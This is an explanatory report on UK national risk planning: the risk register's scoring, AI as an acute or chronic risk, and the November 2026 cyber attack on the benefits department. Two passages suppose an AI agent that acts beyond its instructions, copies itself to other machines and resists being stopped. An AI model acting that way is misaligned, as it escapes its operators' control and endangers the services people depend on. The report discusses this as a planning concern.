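# Government planning for catastrophic AI-enabled risks, and whether states can respond

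## How governments plan for catastrophes, and where AI enters the plans

Governments keep lists of the worst emergencies they might face and write plans for them. The usual entries are floods, pandemics, blackouts, terrorist attacks and war. A national risk register is the published form of such a list, with scores for how likely each emergency is and how much harm it would do. Planners use it to decide what to stockpile, whom to train and which department is responsible for what.

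AI is now part of this planning too. *Are we ready?*, a November 2026 report by the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, cites the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, as saying that AI is "supercharging" risks ranging from cyber attacks to biological weapons. Trading systems that react to one another could disrupt financial markets. An autonomous system could also cause an emergency without an attacker if the people responsible for it could no longer constrain it, a situation known as loss of control. It is an open question whether plans made for floods and influenza suit such events, and whether governments could carry those plans out.

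Britain is a convenient example because it publishes its risk register and much of the method behind it. The register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July.

### One risk through the planning cycle

The UK Government's *The Amber Book* (2025), the manual for crisis management in central government, divides the work on any risk into a cycle of eight stages: anticipation, assessment, prevention, preparation, validation, response, recovery and learning. For a national power outage, the cycle starts with officials and outside experts agreeing that the whole grid could fail and that the failure would be bad enough to need a plan. When choosing which emergencies to plan for, they look for a set varied enough that a country ready for those would be ready for many others,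 rather than trying to list everything that could go wrong.

Next they write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event after highly unlikely extremes are excluded. For example, in the scenario for a total failure of the grid, everyone without a generator loses power at once and without warning, and water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications quickly fail too. The Cabinet Office tells readers of the register that the scenario is not a forecast of what will probably happen. According to an official description of the method published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), every risk gets such a scenario because the government might otherwise compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. However, officials don't plan for whatever they exclude as too unlikely, and when a technology has little history, nobody has firm grounds for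 saying which scenarios are plausible.

The scenario then gets an impact score and a likelihood score, each from one to five. The impact score reflects the most severe consequences across seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, essential services and the economy. The likelihood score reflects the chance of the event within five years for accidents and natural hazards, but within two years for attacks. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the period for attacks is shorter because malicious threats change much more quickly. The likelihood bands are wide, with boundaries at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%. A national power outage, for example, has a low likelihood score and the highest possible impact score.

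In the UK, the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, names a lead government department for each risk, usually the one that already makes policy in the area. The energy department leads on power, and the Treasury leads on financial services. The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) gives the lead department duties at every stage, from identifying the risk to running the recovery, though another department can take over partway through. In that edition, the environment department led the response to floods and the housing department led the recovery.

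The lead department writes the plan, and the Cabinet Office now shares the lead on the gravest risks. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK Government (2025) described who would do what in a blackout. The energy department would work with the National Energy System Operator to restore power, every other department would deal with the effects on its own sector, such as hospitals or schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate. The Cabinet Office has also written an internal plan for each catastrophic risk, with rough thresholds for when it should take charge.

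A plan like this depends on equipment and people, many of them at private companies, and ministers cannot supply equipment such as generators once an emergency has begun. The UK Government advises the owners of critical infrastructure, the systems a country cannot do without, to make sure their important sites have working generators and to check which of their suppliers need constant power.

To rehearse its plans, the UK government planned one large national exercise a year from 2026 to 2030. Exercise Pegasus, held before these, was the largest national rehearsal of a pandemic in British history, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). It ran over three main days and involved central departments, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and local emergency planners. Its first findings contributed to a new pandemic strategy in March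 2026.

If the blackout happens, local responders act first, and central government provides what they cannot. For the largest emergencies, ministers and officials meet in COBR, the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. Afterwards, the government revises its scenario and plans. It can also learn from disasters abroad. The 2026 register, for example, includes lessons from the voltage surge that blacked out much of Spain and Portugal in 2025.

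### Planning for consequences

In all-hazards planning, a government prepares for the consequences that many emergencies share, such as loss of power or mass illness, whatever the cause. A generator, for example, works the same whether a storm, a software fault or a foreign intelligence service cut the power. British officials use the risk assessment to identify these shared consequences. They then build general capabilities to respond to them, each with its own lead department, and add special preparations where a particular risk needs them.

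Working this way makes sense because nobody can predict how a given emergency will unfold, and a separate stockpile for each of the register's 95 risks and linked scenarios would be wasteful. Some crises also arrive with no notice. The UK Government's *Amber Book* gives the example of a cyber attack on the health and social care system. The government then has to respond with whatever general capability it already has.

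This approach is useful for AI-enabled attacks because planners can prepare for the effects without foreseeing exactly how an attack would work. But it has two weaknesses. First, unlike a flood, an attacker can adapt to the response. One who still has access to a network can break it again after engineers repair it, so responders have to remove the attacker as well as restore the service. Second, shared capabilities run short when several emergencies happen at once and all need the same teams. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee judged British plans to be largely out of date because they deal with a power cut, a cyber attack or a biochemical hazard on its own, and not with several of these together or one setting off another. AI could make such combinations more common if it lets a small group attack many targets at the same time.

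### Three ways AI can appear in a plan

A blackout is an acute risk, meaning a discrete, time-limited event that needs an emergency response. The government separates these from chronic risks, which are long-term problems, such as climate change or resistance to antibiotics, that wear down security, the economy or ways of life over years. The distinction is not sharp, since Covid-19 caused repeated emergencies and was also a long-term problem, but much of the government's planning depends on it. Each acute risk is given a worst-case scenario, a score out of five and a lead department. Chronic risks have no single lead department and are covered in a separate document, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis*, which groups 26 of them under seven themes.

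One way AI can enter a plan is by making a listed acute risk more likely or more severe. For example, AI can automate the launching of cyber attacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. In such cases, planners keep the risk's entry, lead department and plan, and adjust the assessment. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) draws on 18 months of work, including expert roundtables, on nuclear, biological, cyber and military dangers. Its main finding is that AI changes the speed, scale, complexity and interaction of existing risks, as well as adding a new category of risk.

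Adjusting a score may not capture much of that. If AI doubled the chance of some attack over two years, from 2% to 4%, the likelihood score would not change, because both figures fall in the band from 1% to 5%. There is no separate scale for speed. An attack that used to take a week and now takes an hour could be rated as equally damaging and still defeat a plan that gives officials a day to convene.

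AI can also appear as a chronic risk, which is how Britain classes its general impact. A convincing deepfake of a minister, for example, may cause no emergency on any particular day, but years of such videos could leave people unwilling to believe anything a public institution tells them, including a genuine warning. Chronic risks have no lead department, on the reasoning that they cut across all of government, but the danger is that no department will deal with them. To address this, the government requires the owners of acute risks to show, each time they update an assessment, how chronic risks such as AI affect theirs. That seems sensible, but it depends on whether the people who assess risks to, say, the water supply know enough about AI to do so.

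Finally, AI can itself be the emergency. For example, a company might put an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, in charge of its network. The agent might then act beyond its instructions, copy itself to other machines, and keep running after the operators try to stop it. There may be no criminal to arrest or faulty part to replace. In the Cabinet Office's 12 October announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government accepted that a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle. It gave two bodies the job of working out how to respond: the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises on cyber security and helps with serious attacks, and the AI Security Institute, which tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities.

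A plan that treats AI only as an aggravating factor will lead responders to look for an attacker. If there isn't one, they will lose time, which the government itself says would be short.

### What a response requires

Response capacity is a state's ability to deal with an emergency once it has begun. It has five parts, and each can fail in its own way.

To detect emerging crises, lead departments watch for warning signs in their own sectors, and a Cabinet Office team monitors open sources round the clock. When detection fails, an intruder can go unnoticed in a hospital network for months, or patients in six cities can have the same unusual infection without anyone connecting the cases. Open sources would be little help in detecting an AI system misbehaving inside a company's data centre unless someone there disclosed it. That is presumably one reason the government said in October that it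 would look at how companies could identify and report near misses.

Understanding means knowing what is happening, why, and how far it has spread. In a British crisis, officials prepare a shared account of the situation for decision-makers, which the UK Government's *The Little Amber Book* calls the Commonly Recognised Information Picture. The typical failure is a confident but wrong diagnosis. For example, officials might see that payments have stopped, mistake an attack for a bad software update, and restore the systems while the attacker still has access.

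Someone with authority then has to decide in time to affect the outcome. This can fail because the decision is slow or because it is unclear who should make it. If no department is clearly responsible for an emergency, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister on who should lead and coordinates the response in the meantime. That rule would probably have applied to an AI emergency in 2023, because an AI system out of control was not among the 46 types of emergency in that year's list of lead departments.

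To respond to an AI emergency, a government needs legal authority and practical know-how as well as money and good intentions. A minister may decide that a data centre must disconnect a system and find that no law allows the order. Or the law may allow it, but nobody in government knows how to disconnect the system without also cutting off a hospital that depends on the same machines.

Recovery gets the least attention. Services may return within days while the records they rely on stay unreliable for a year. The UK Government also warns that a water outage could overwhelm the standard response if it affected hundreds of thousands of customers or lasted weeks or months.

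A weakness in any one of the five parts can make the whole effort fail. If each part worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work together only about a third of the time. The parts are not really independent, since a state that detects a problem early has more time for everything that follows, but the rough calculation shows how a government can look competent at every stage and still fail.

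### What a register entry proves

An entry on a register shows that officials considered an emergency, wrote a scenario and scored it, but not that the country has any of this capacity. The register also describes the capabilities a response would require, which may differ from those the country has.

Britain had a pandemic scenario before Covid-19 arrived in 2020, but it was for the wrong disease, influenza. The Cabinet Office reports that planning has since widened to cover all five routes by which diseases spread.

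The government measures capability separately, in an internal exercise called the National Capabilities Assessment. In 2026 it reviewed 23 response capabilities against the worst-case scenarios, and for the first time it had a dedicated team to challenge the results. The Cabinet Office has said publicly that the government is addressing "systemic findings" from the assessment, but not what they are. In November 2026 it published 79 pages of guidance, the *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026), partly so that departments can assess themselves against a common standard. Self-assessment is better than no assessment, but departments have an obvious incentive to rate themselves generously. The independent panels that the Cabinet Office began piloting in December 2025 should be a harder test, at least for the gravest risks.

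A risk's absence from the register also doesn't mean the country is unprepared for it. The country may still have much of what it would need, because general capabilities apply to many risks. For example, specialists who can trace an intruder through a network would be useful against a runaway AI agent.

They might not be enough, however. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the science and technology department already covered such scenarios in a separate AI risk register. Eight months later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government would "establish a specialist capability" for major incidents involving AI agents. The government had therefore listed the risk for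 at least eight months without having the specialists to deal with it.

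## Britain's National Risk Register and its treatment of AI

The July 2026 register has 95 entries: 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. A linked scenario is a second version of a risk already on the list, such as a regional power failure alongside a national one. The entries describe nationally significant events, ranging from assassinations to dam collapses and outbreaks of animal disease. AI has no entry of its own, though it could make many of these events worse. The government considers AI in an analysis of long-term risks, in the assessments behind the existing entries, and in a separate register that the science department keeps.

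### The new entries

Many of the risks the government added in 2026 are digital. New entries cover cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, as well as unintentional national disruption to data infrastructure. Another, "digital resilience failure", builds on the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The other additions are interference in the democratic process, serious disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas transmission network.

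That makes eight, but the register's press release, the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), puts the number of new risks at seven. The UK Government's guide to the register describes seven of the eight and leaves out police systems. The totals suggest that seven is right. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) covered 89 risks, and the government has since removed one, a disruption of Russian gas supplies. Adding seven to the remaining 88 gives the new total of 95. If all eight are new, a second old entry must have disappeared, perhaps by merging with another.

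Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the scenarios for the digital entries. In the attack on data infrastructure, a sophisticated attacker gets into one or more colocation data centres, where many companies rent space for their servers, and steals customer records or trade secrets. Restoring the systems takes days or weeks, and restoring the information could take years. In the attack on water, an intruder reaches the computers that run a water company's equipment and releases destructive malware, so staff can no longer monitor or control the system. Recovery could take several months. In the police scenario, investigations are compromised and officers have no access to intelligence, with the worst effects lasting several days. In the broadest scenario, a digital failure shuts down communications, emergency services, transport,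 border control and financial systems, along with large numbers of smartphones.

None of these scenarios requires AI, although the Cabinet Office linked the new cyber entries to "a rapid increase in the sophistication and proliferation of artificial intelligence". The government's view of AI risk seems to have changed. The 2025 register gave two examples of what AI might do: spread more misinformation and, "if handled improperly", make the economy less competitive. The 2026 guide gave automated cyber attacks as its example.

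### How the scores work

Departments estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from data, modelling and expert judgement. For attacks, they weigh whether anyone intends to carry one out, whether they are capable of it, and how vulnerable the target is. They then turn the result into a percentage.

AI mostly affects capability and vulnerability. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reported a warning from Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), about a coming surge in cyber incidents. Horne explained that attackers can now find and exploit, on a huge scale, weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years. He did not think AI had led to new ways to attack. Defenders can use the same tools. According to the Cabinet Office, two government pilots of frontier AI had helped to find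 and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities by October 2026. An assessor therefore has to guess whether attackers or defenders will find a given weakness first. The evidence didn't settle this in November, when officials saw a surge in newly discovered flaws but not yet a matching rise in their exploitation.

Officials score a risk's impact from zero to five on each of seven dimensions and combine the results: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. For deaths, level three ("moderate") covers 41 to 200, level four covers 201 to 1,000, and level five covers anything higher. For economic cost, each level is ten times the one below, from millions of pounds at level one to tens of billions at level five.

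The top level, level five, has no upper limit, so an event that killed 1,100 people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed a million. This has little effect on whether to make a plan, since anything at level five should have one. But it matters a great deal when ministers divide money between catastrophes, and some of the AI-enabled catastrophes that people worry about would be far above the threshold.

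The likelihood scores have a different problem, because the government scores attacks over two years and accidents over five. Of the two entries on data infrastructure, the cyber attack scored three for impact and the accidental disruption four, but both scored four for likelihood, meaning a 5–25% chance. Because the periods differ, the same score does not mean that the two are equally likely.

To compare them, convert both to a yearly chance. If an event has a chance *p* of happening at least once in *n* years, and the chance is the same every year, then:

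yearly chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*)

At the bottom of the band, where *p* is 5%, the annual probability is 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or 1.0%, for the accident and 1 − 0.95^(1/2), or 2.5%, for the attack. At the top, where *p* is 25%, it is 5.6% for the accident and 13.4% for the attack. The same calculation works for the other bands.

| Likelihood score | Chance over the scoring period | Yearly chance, accidents and natural hazards | Yearly chance, attacks |
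|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.04% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | over 25% | over 5.6% | over 13.4% |

An attack at the edge of a band is therefore roughly two and a half times as likely in any given year as an accident at the same edge, which is enough to change some scores. An attack with a 12% chance over two years scores four. If the same yearly chance continued for five years, the total would be about 27%, and a natural hazard with that chance would score five. The UK government says its scale allows "like-for-like comparison between risks", but the likelihood scores don't quite do that. The distortion always makes attacks look less likely than they are, relative to floods and accidents.

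AI strengthens the government's case for a shorter period because it makes attackers' abilities even harder to predict. It also casts doubt on the assumption that the yearly chance stays constant. If attacks get easier every year, the five-year figure for that attack would be higher than 27%. Printing a yearly chance next to each score would fix most of the problem with almost no effort.

In November 2026 the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, the same period over which the register scores attacks. The warning is compatible with a score of 5–25%, because the score is for the reasonable worst-case scenario and most attacks would do less damage.

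The government also groups its most sensitive risks by theme and publishes the average score for each group, to protect national security and commercial information. This is probably why Infosecurity Magazine reports the same scores for the new attacks on data, water and police systems, even though months of disrupted water supply and several days of degraded policing are very different emergencies.

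Averaging the scores of a group of attacks obscures the worst one, even more than averaging their costs would. If one attack would cost £20 million (level two) and another £2 billion (level four), their average score is three, which corresponds to hundreds of millions of pounds, but their average cost is about £1 billion, which is level four.

The register's ratings can be confusing, as with water. In 2026 the government raised the impact of an accidental failure of the water supply to catastrophic, after finding that the effects on essential services would be much worse than it had thought. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from BCI, a professional body for business continuity, names this risk and a pandemic as the most severe on the register. Yet the register rates a cyber attack on water as only moderate. This may be because the scenario involves a single company, or because milder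 attacks lower the average for the group, but the published scores don't show which.

The government acknowledges that the scores are imprecise. Each has a confidence rating that takes account of the quality of the evidence, the assumptions and outside events, and lines on each risk's own chart show the uncertainty. For the digital failure, Infosecurity Magazine gives a range from 1% to over 25% for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact. These ranges are consistent with a score of four on both scales, with one level of uncertainty in each direction.

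### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025 is the UK government's main public assessment of AI as a national risk. The Cabinet Office wrote it with the Government Office for Science. The government did not score the 26 risks because it considers probabilities less useful for problems that are continuous and spread across society. Officials instead reviewed the literature on each risk, held workshops about possible futures, and mapped the links between risks.

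The four-page AI chapter concentrates on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Officials wrote that the computing power used to train AI was doubling every three to four months, and that advances could outpace safety measures. They also covered harms including biased decisions, fraud, child sexual abuse material, disinformation, lost jobs, lower tax revenue and rising energy use.

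The chapter says little about emergencies. One of its three example vulnerabilities is that AI may increase the risk of cyber attacks and enable new attackers. The other two are bias against vulnerable groups and the automation of repetitive jobs. A diagram at the end links AI to the register's entries on cyber attack and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack, with a note that frontier AI might help someone design a bioweapon. The chapter does not mention loss of control.

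The examples of mitigation are the AI Security Institute, the NHS AI Lab and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. The last is a partnership with universities, industry and the intelligence agencies that the government announced in 2024. These bodies test, study and coordinate, as one would expect for a chronic risk, where the remedy is better policy over many years. Their work would not restore service at a water company whose pumps had failed.

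The analysis also contains a workshop exercise for businesses and other organisations. In the sample scenario, criminals use AI to design ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Firms try to hire more security staff but can't find enough, so they remain exposed. Participants trace the consequences over the next 20 years and beyond. A company could learn something useful about recruitment from this exercise, but not much about how to respond to an attack.

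Timing is a more serious weakness. Officials called the analysis a snapshot, and ministers plan to publish another before the current Parliament ends, which could be as late as 2029. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand wrote that "The timeline is not years, it is months" in an alert about AI's effect on cyber attack and defence, Martin reported.

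A month later, the Cabinet Office still placed AI under "longer term challenges" in its progress report on resilience. The report's section on nearer risks covered heatwaves, El Niño and energy prices.

### AI within existing entries and in a separate register

Risk owners must show how AI affects their acute risks, a requirement meant to keep the register from going out of date in the same way. This should work reasonably well for any single entry. For example, the energy department knows how an attacker could damage the grid, and it can ask AI specialists how much easier that has become. The government has also moved to what it calls dynamic assessment, so officials can revise a risk in the classified assessment whenever the evidence changes, without waiting for the next edition.

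This becomes a problem when AI makes many risks slightly worse at once. Suppose ten departments are each responsible for a risk like the one in the earlier example, where the chance of an attack doubles from 2% to 4% but the score stays the same. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one happens rises from 18% to 34%. They might well not be independent, since a single new model could help several groups of attackers in the same month. Several emergencies could then happen at once, which is the situation British plans handle worst.

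Each risk owner would report a small change, and somebody would have to notice that the changes added up to a large one. In *National Security*, Jarvis (2026) told Parliament in March that policy makers are "encouraged" to identify linked and compound risks at every update. This ought to be a duty because so much depends on it, and the Cabinet Office is the obvious body to carry it out.

The science department's AI risk register is a partial answer, since it looks at AI as a whole. In his February 2026 reply to the question about adding loss of control to the national register, Jarvis said that the department's register covered "the full spectrum of AI risks", including those to defence, the economy and society. He neither agreed to the addition nor ruled it out. He said that the government keeps all the entries under review so that the scenarios are as useful as possible for emergency planning,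 and noted that AI already appeared as a chronic risk. The July edition of the national register had no new entry for loss of control.

A week after that reply, Narayan told Parliament that the government was preparing for "the possibility of very rapid progress with transformative impacts". The government evidently takes the subject seriously, but a line in a departmental register may not serve the same purpose as an entry on the national one. A national entry comes with a worst-case scenario, a score, a lead department and a place in the government's tests of its own capabilities. Jarvis did not indicate that the department's register comes with any of these.

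### Whether AI should have its own entry

The UK government's own rule supports adding a separate scenario for a major incident involving AI agents. A risk gets an additional scenario if that scenario would have substantially different impacts or "require significantly different planning". In October 2026 the Cabinet Office said that responding to such an incident would require "new expertise and capabilities", and a response that needs those very likely needs different planning too.

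An entry would also require a department to describe the worst plausible incident in writing. When the government next checked its capabilities against its worst-case scenarios, officials would have to ask whether anyone could find and shut down an AI agent that had copied itself across several companies' machines. Cloud providers, hospitals and local emergency planners would have a published scenario to plan against.

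One good argument against a broad entry for "AI" in the National Risk Register is that AI, like electricity, is a technology and not an event. That argument doesn't apply to a narrow entry for loss of control over AI.

Another objection, from all-hazards planning, is that an AI entry would duplicate existing ones if the consequences are the same whatever the cause. But the government has been willing to list a cause separately when it changes the response. The register has one entry for failure of the water supply and another for a cyber attack on the water supply, presumably because it takes different people to repair a burst main and to remove an intruder from a network.

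A single AI entry owned by the science department might also lead other departments, such as energy and transport, to put less effort into working out how AI affects their own risks. That is a good reason to keep this duty on risk owners, whatever else changes.

The hardest objection is that nobody has a record of past losses of control from which to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophic one. The government does score other events that have never happened in the form it describes. For example, it gives a 5–25% chance over five years to a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, in which up to half the population might fall ill. But pandemics have a long history, which limits how wrong that estimate can be. A number for loss of control would be much closer to a guess. A score of one might give departments an excuse to do nothing, while a score of four would be difficult to defend to a sceptical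 Treasury. Wide uncertainty lines would help, though people tend to remember only the central estimate.

Deliberate attacks that use AI should probably stay in the register's existing entries, provided that someone adds up their effects across those entries. Loss of control is different because it needs no attacker and would require expertise that the government has not yet developed. A narrow entry for it that includes a statement of uncertainty would be better than none. The science department already covers such scenarios, so some of the work must exist.

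### The machinery around the register

Several parts of government would respond to an AI emergency. In 2025 the Cabinet Office formed the COBR Directorate by merging the long-term resilience and crisis management teams. The Cabinet Office and lead departments jointly chair catastrophic risk boards for the most serious risks. The UK Government reports that these boards now meet more regularly and examine individual sectors' plans in more depth, and that they can escalate problems to a National Security Council committee where ministers discuss resilience. There is no obvious way for this system to take up a risk that has no lead department.

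The Government Office for Science looks further ahead, and in 2023 it wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030. In one, powerful but unpredictable open models cause serious harm through accidents and misuse. Others describe a workforce in upheaval, a "Wild West" of poorly controlled uses, and very advanced systems that leave society in a precarious position. In the last, AI disappoints. Officials use scenarios like these to test whether a policy would work in quite different futures, so the scenarios have no probabilities attached and are not contingency plans. The one in which AI disappoints already looks like the least useful of the five to plan for.

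At the political level, the government now has a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which the Cabinet Office described in October as leading the wider work on AI, and a new AI Cabinet Committee. Ministers on a Cabinet committee can take decisions for the whole government, so this one could settle a dispute between the science department and the Treasury over who should pay for a response team. Both bodies are better suited to making policy than to running an emergency. If an incident unfolded over a few hours, COBR would take the decisions, and there would be no time to settle which department had the right specialists.

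The government is also rewriting its "War Books", the classified crisis plans that help departments prepare to respond to threats against the country. The Cabinet Office coordinates the plans, and officials last updated them in 2004, before most organisations had moved any work to cloud providers. The new versions are part of the Home Defence Programme, which aims to align military and civilian planning for a period of conflict or heightened hostility.

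In 2027 the programme will hold Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, which the Cabinet Office calls the largest home defence exercise in decades. It will last several days and will probably involve ministers and hundreds of officials. It will cover hybrid attacks, in which a hostile state combines methods such as cyber attacks on the power grid, sabotage of undersea cables and disinformation. The government intends it to complement NATO's own exercise, CMX27.

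The exercise would be a good opportunity to find out how officials cope when AI speeds up several attacks at once. The Cabinet Office didn't mention AI when it described the exercise, and the precise scenario will stay classified. A useful test of AI-enabled attacks would have to be designed for that purpose. If the organisers simulated a conventional cyber attack and told participants that AI was behind it, they wouldn't learn whether officials could make a decision in an hour that normally takes a day.

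### What remains classified

Secrecy limits what anyone outside government can conclude about Britain's preparations. The government keeps secret the full risk assessment, the individual scores behind the grouped entries, the War Books and the exercise scenario. There are good reasons for much of this secrecy. For example, a detailed account of which water company was most exposed to attack, and how long it would take to recover, would help an attacker more than almost anyone else.

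The public sees only the result of each assessment, often as an average, so outsiders can't check whether AI has changed any particular score. An unchanged score might mean that officials looked carefully at AI and found little effect, that better defences cancelled out better attacks, or that nobody examined the question closely.

Panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, review the risks, and the government has brought in outside specialists to challenge the classified assessments. The assessments therefore get some independent scrutiny, and it is more valuable than any that readers of the public register could provide. How well it works for AI depends on whether enough of those experts understand frontier models and whether departments change their assessments when the experts disagree.

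The classified assessment may already include an AI emergency, because the UK Government acknowledges that it leaves some highly sensitive areas out of the public register. If so, local resilience forums (the partnerships of emergency services and councils that plan for local emergencies) may know about it, since they use the classified assessment. Most of the companies that run data centres and AI models would not, though they might have to act first.

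## The November 2026 cyber attack on Britain's benefits department

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, spends more than any other British government department. In late November 2026, four months after the government added several digital emergencies to its register, the DWP detected a cyber attack and shut down many of its online services. Ministers soon said that the attackers had used AI. A week later they had published very little evidence for this, but a fair amount was known about how the department had coped.

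### The first week

The DWP detected the attack on the night of Thursday 26 November. At 8:11 the next morning it published a notice titled "Temporary disruption to some DWP online services". In it, DWP (2026) announced that it had taken services offline as a precaution after a "cyber incident", that regular payments would continue, and that people who couldn't use a service should try again later. It was already working with the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which coordinates responses across departments.

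Staff got their own systems back on Friday, but the public portal stayed down, according to ThreatRoundup's *DWP Confirms It Was a Cyber-Attack as the Benefits Portal Stays Dark* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. The Prime Minister's office said that day that there was no evidence anyone had targeted other departments.

The department confirmed on Saturday that the attack was deliberate. ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026) quotes the department as calling it "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems". The word "attempt" leaves open whether the attackers got in.

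On Monday 30 November the DWP put 600 extra staff on its telephone lines, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham answered questions about the attack in Parliament. Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, came back online on Wednesday 2 December. Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*, a digest of news coverage that cites the BBC and the Guardian for both dates, reports that the online services for pensions and Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, were still down that Wednesday.

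On Thursday 3 December, the minister Lilian Greenwood said in a written answer that the department was still working to bring services back and had not estimated the cost (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* that access to Universal Credit might come and go at first.

### Who lost access and who was paid

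The shutdown affected most of the department's online services. Citizens Advice's *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack* lists nine benefits and pensions, including the state pension, Carer's Allowance and the benefits for people who are out of work or too ill to work. It also lists Tell Us Once, which bereaved families use to report a death.

The largest group was the 8.4 million people who claim Universal Credit. Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026), citing the Independent, reported that they could not reach their online journals, which they use to report changes in their lives and contact the department. A self-employed claimant who had to report the month's earnings would have noticed the outage at once, while a pensioner who receives the same amount every time might never have noticed it. Someone who lost a job that Friday couldn't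 make a claim online.

Most importantly, payments mostly seem to have continued. The DWP makes about 2.5 million a day. Friday's payments arrived, but this didn't show that the payment system was still working because, according to Semblen's digest, insiders told the Guardian that the department would have sent them earlier in the week. Better evidence came the following Tuesday, when Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reported that payments were still being made.

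Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* mentions, however, that some claimants reported missed or delayed payments, though it gives no number. These reports are compatible with the department's statement that payments were normal. If one payment in a thousand had failed, 2,500 people a day would have gone without money, but the system as a whole would still have appeared to work normally. Some payments are also missed or delayed in an ordinary week. Without knowing how many, nobody can tell whether the attack caused the problems that claimants reported.

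The DWP promised that people would not lose money or face sanctions, which are cuts in benefit for breaking the rules, because of things they couldn't do during the outage. For most benefits, it can avoid the loss of money by backdating claims. But Citizens Advice warns that claims for Personal Independence Payment, Disability Living Allowance and Attendance Allowance can't be backdated. People could still claim these by telephone, but a disabled person who gave up on a busy line on Friday and got through on Tuesday might have lost several days' money, unless the department made an exception. Citizens Advice told callers who couldn't get through to write down when they called and how long they waited, presumably in case of a dispute.

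The telephone lines were a poor substitute for a website. If each of the 600 extra staff took 40 calls, they could answer 24,000 a day, enough for about 0.3% of Universal Credit claimants. That would help people with urgent problems if everyone else waited.

### Whether AI was involved

Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated the use of AI tools, and went further later in the same answer, saying "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". His own office was more careful in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published the same day, writing only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" that AI tools had enabled it. Pat McFadden, the Work and Pensions Secretary, told the Commons that his department believed AI tools had enabled the attack.

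As Martin reported, the government did not say which agency had made the assessment, or whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. It also had not published how the attack worked.

The cautious wording fits the public evidence better. Speed alone can't settle the question, because attackers have for decades used ordinary automated software that works much faster than a person can type. Better evidence would be an attacker failing, working out why, and trying a sensible alternative within seconds, on many systems at once. The "nature" of the activity may refer to something like this.

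An investigator could use the speed of an attack to estimate the chance that AI was involved. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a third of serious attacks now involve AI, and that activity this fast is three times as likely in those attacks as in others. Seeing such activity would then raise the chance that AI was involved from 33% to 60%. With numbers like these, the Prime Minister could reasonably say that AI was probably involved, but not that he was confirming it. He may have seen much stronger evidence in private, such as records of what the attackers did.

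There are also reasons to be wary of the label. Burnham used it in an appearance that was largely about keeping AI under human control, and the attack was a convenient illustration. An attack by advanced AI is also less embarrassing for a department than one that succeeded because somebody hadn't fixed an old fault. It would still not be surprising if the claim were true, because AI-assisted attacks were becoming common at the time.

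Even if it is true, it is weak evidence of who was responsible. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported an FBI warning that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the same AI attack software. On 2 December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was still unknown whether a state was behind the attack on the DWP.

The department said there was no evidence that customer data had been lost, and Burnham said much the same, although some of the affected systems held personal data. Such a statement is weak evidence in the first week that no data was taken, because investigators can need much longer to establish what an intruder copied, especially if the intruder also deleted the records that would show it.

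### Old weaknesses, found faster

Two days before the DWP detected its attack, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyber attacks since September. Three weeks before that statement, officials had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws than before.

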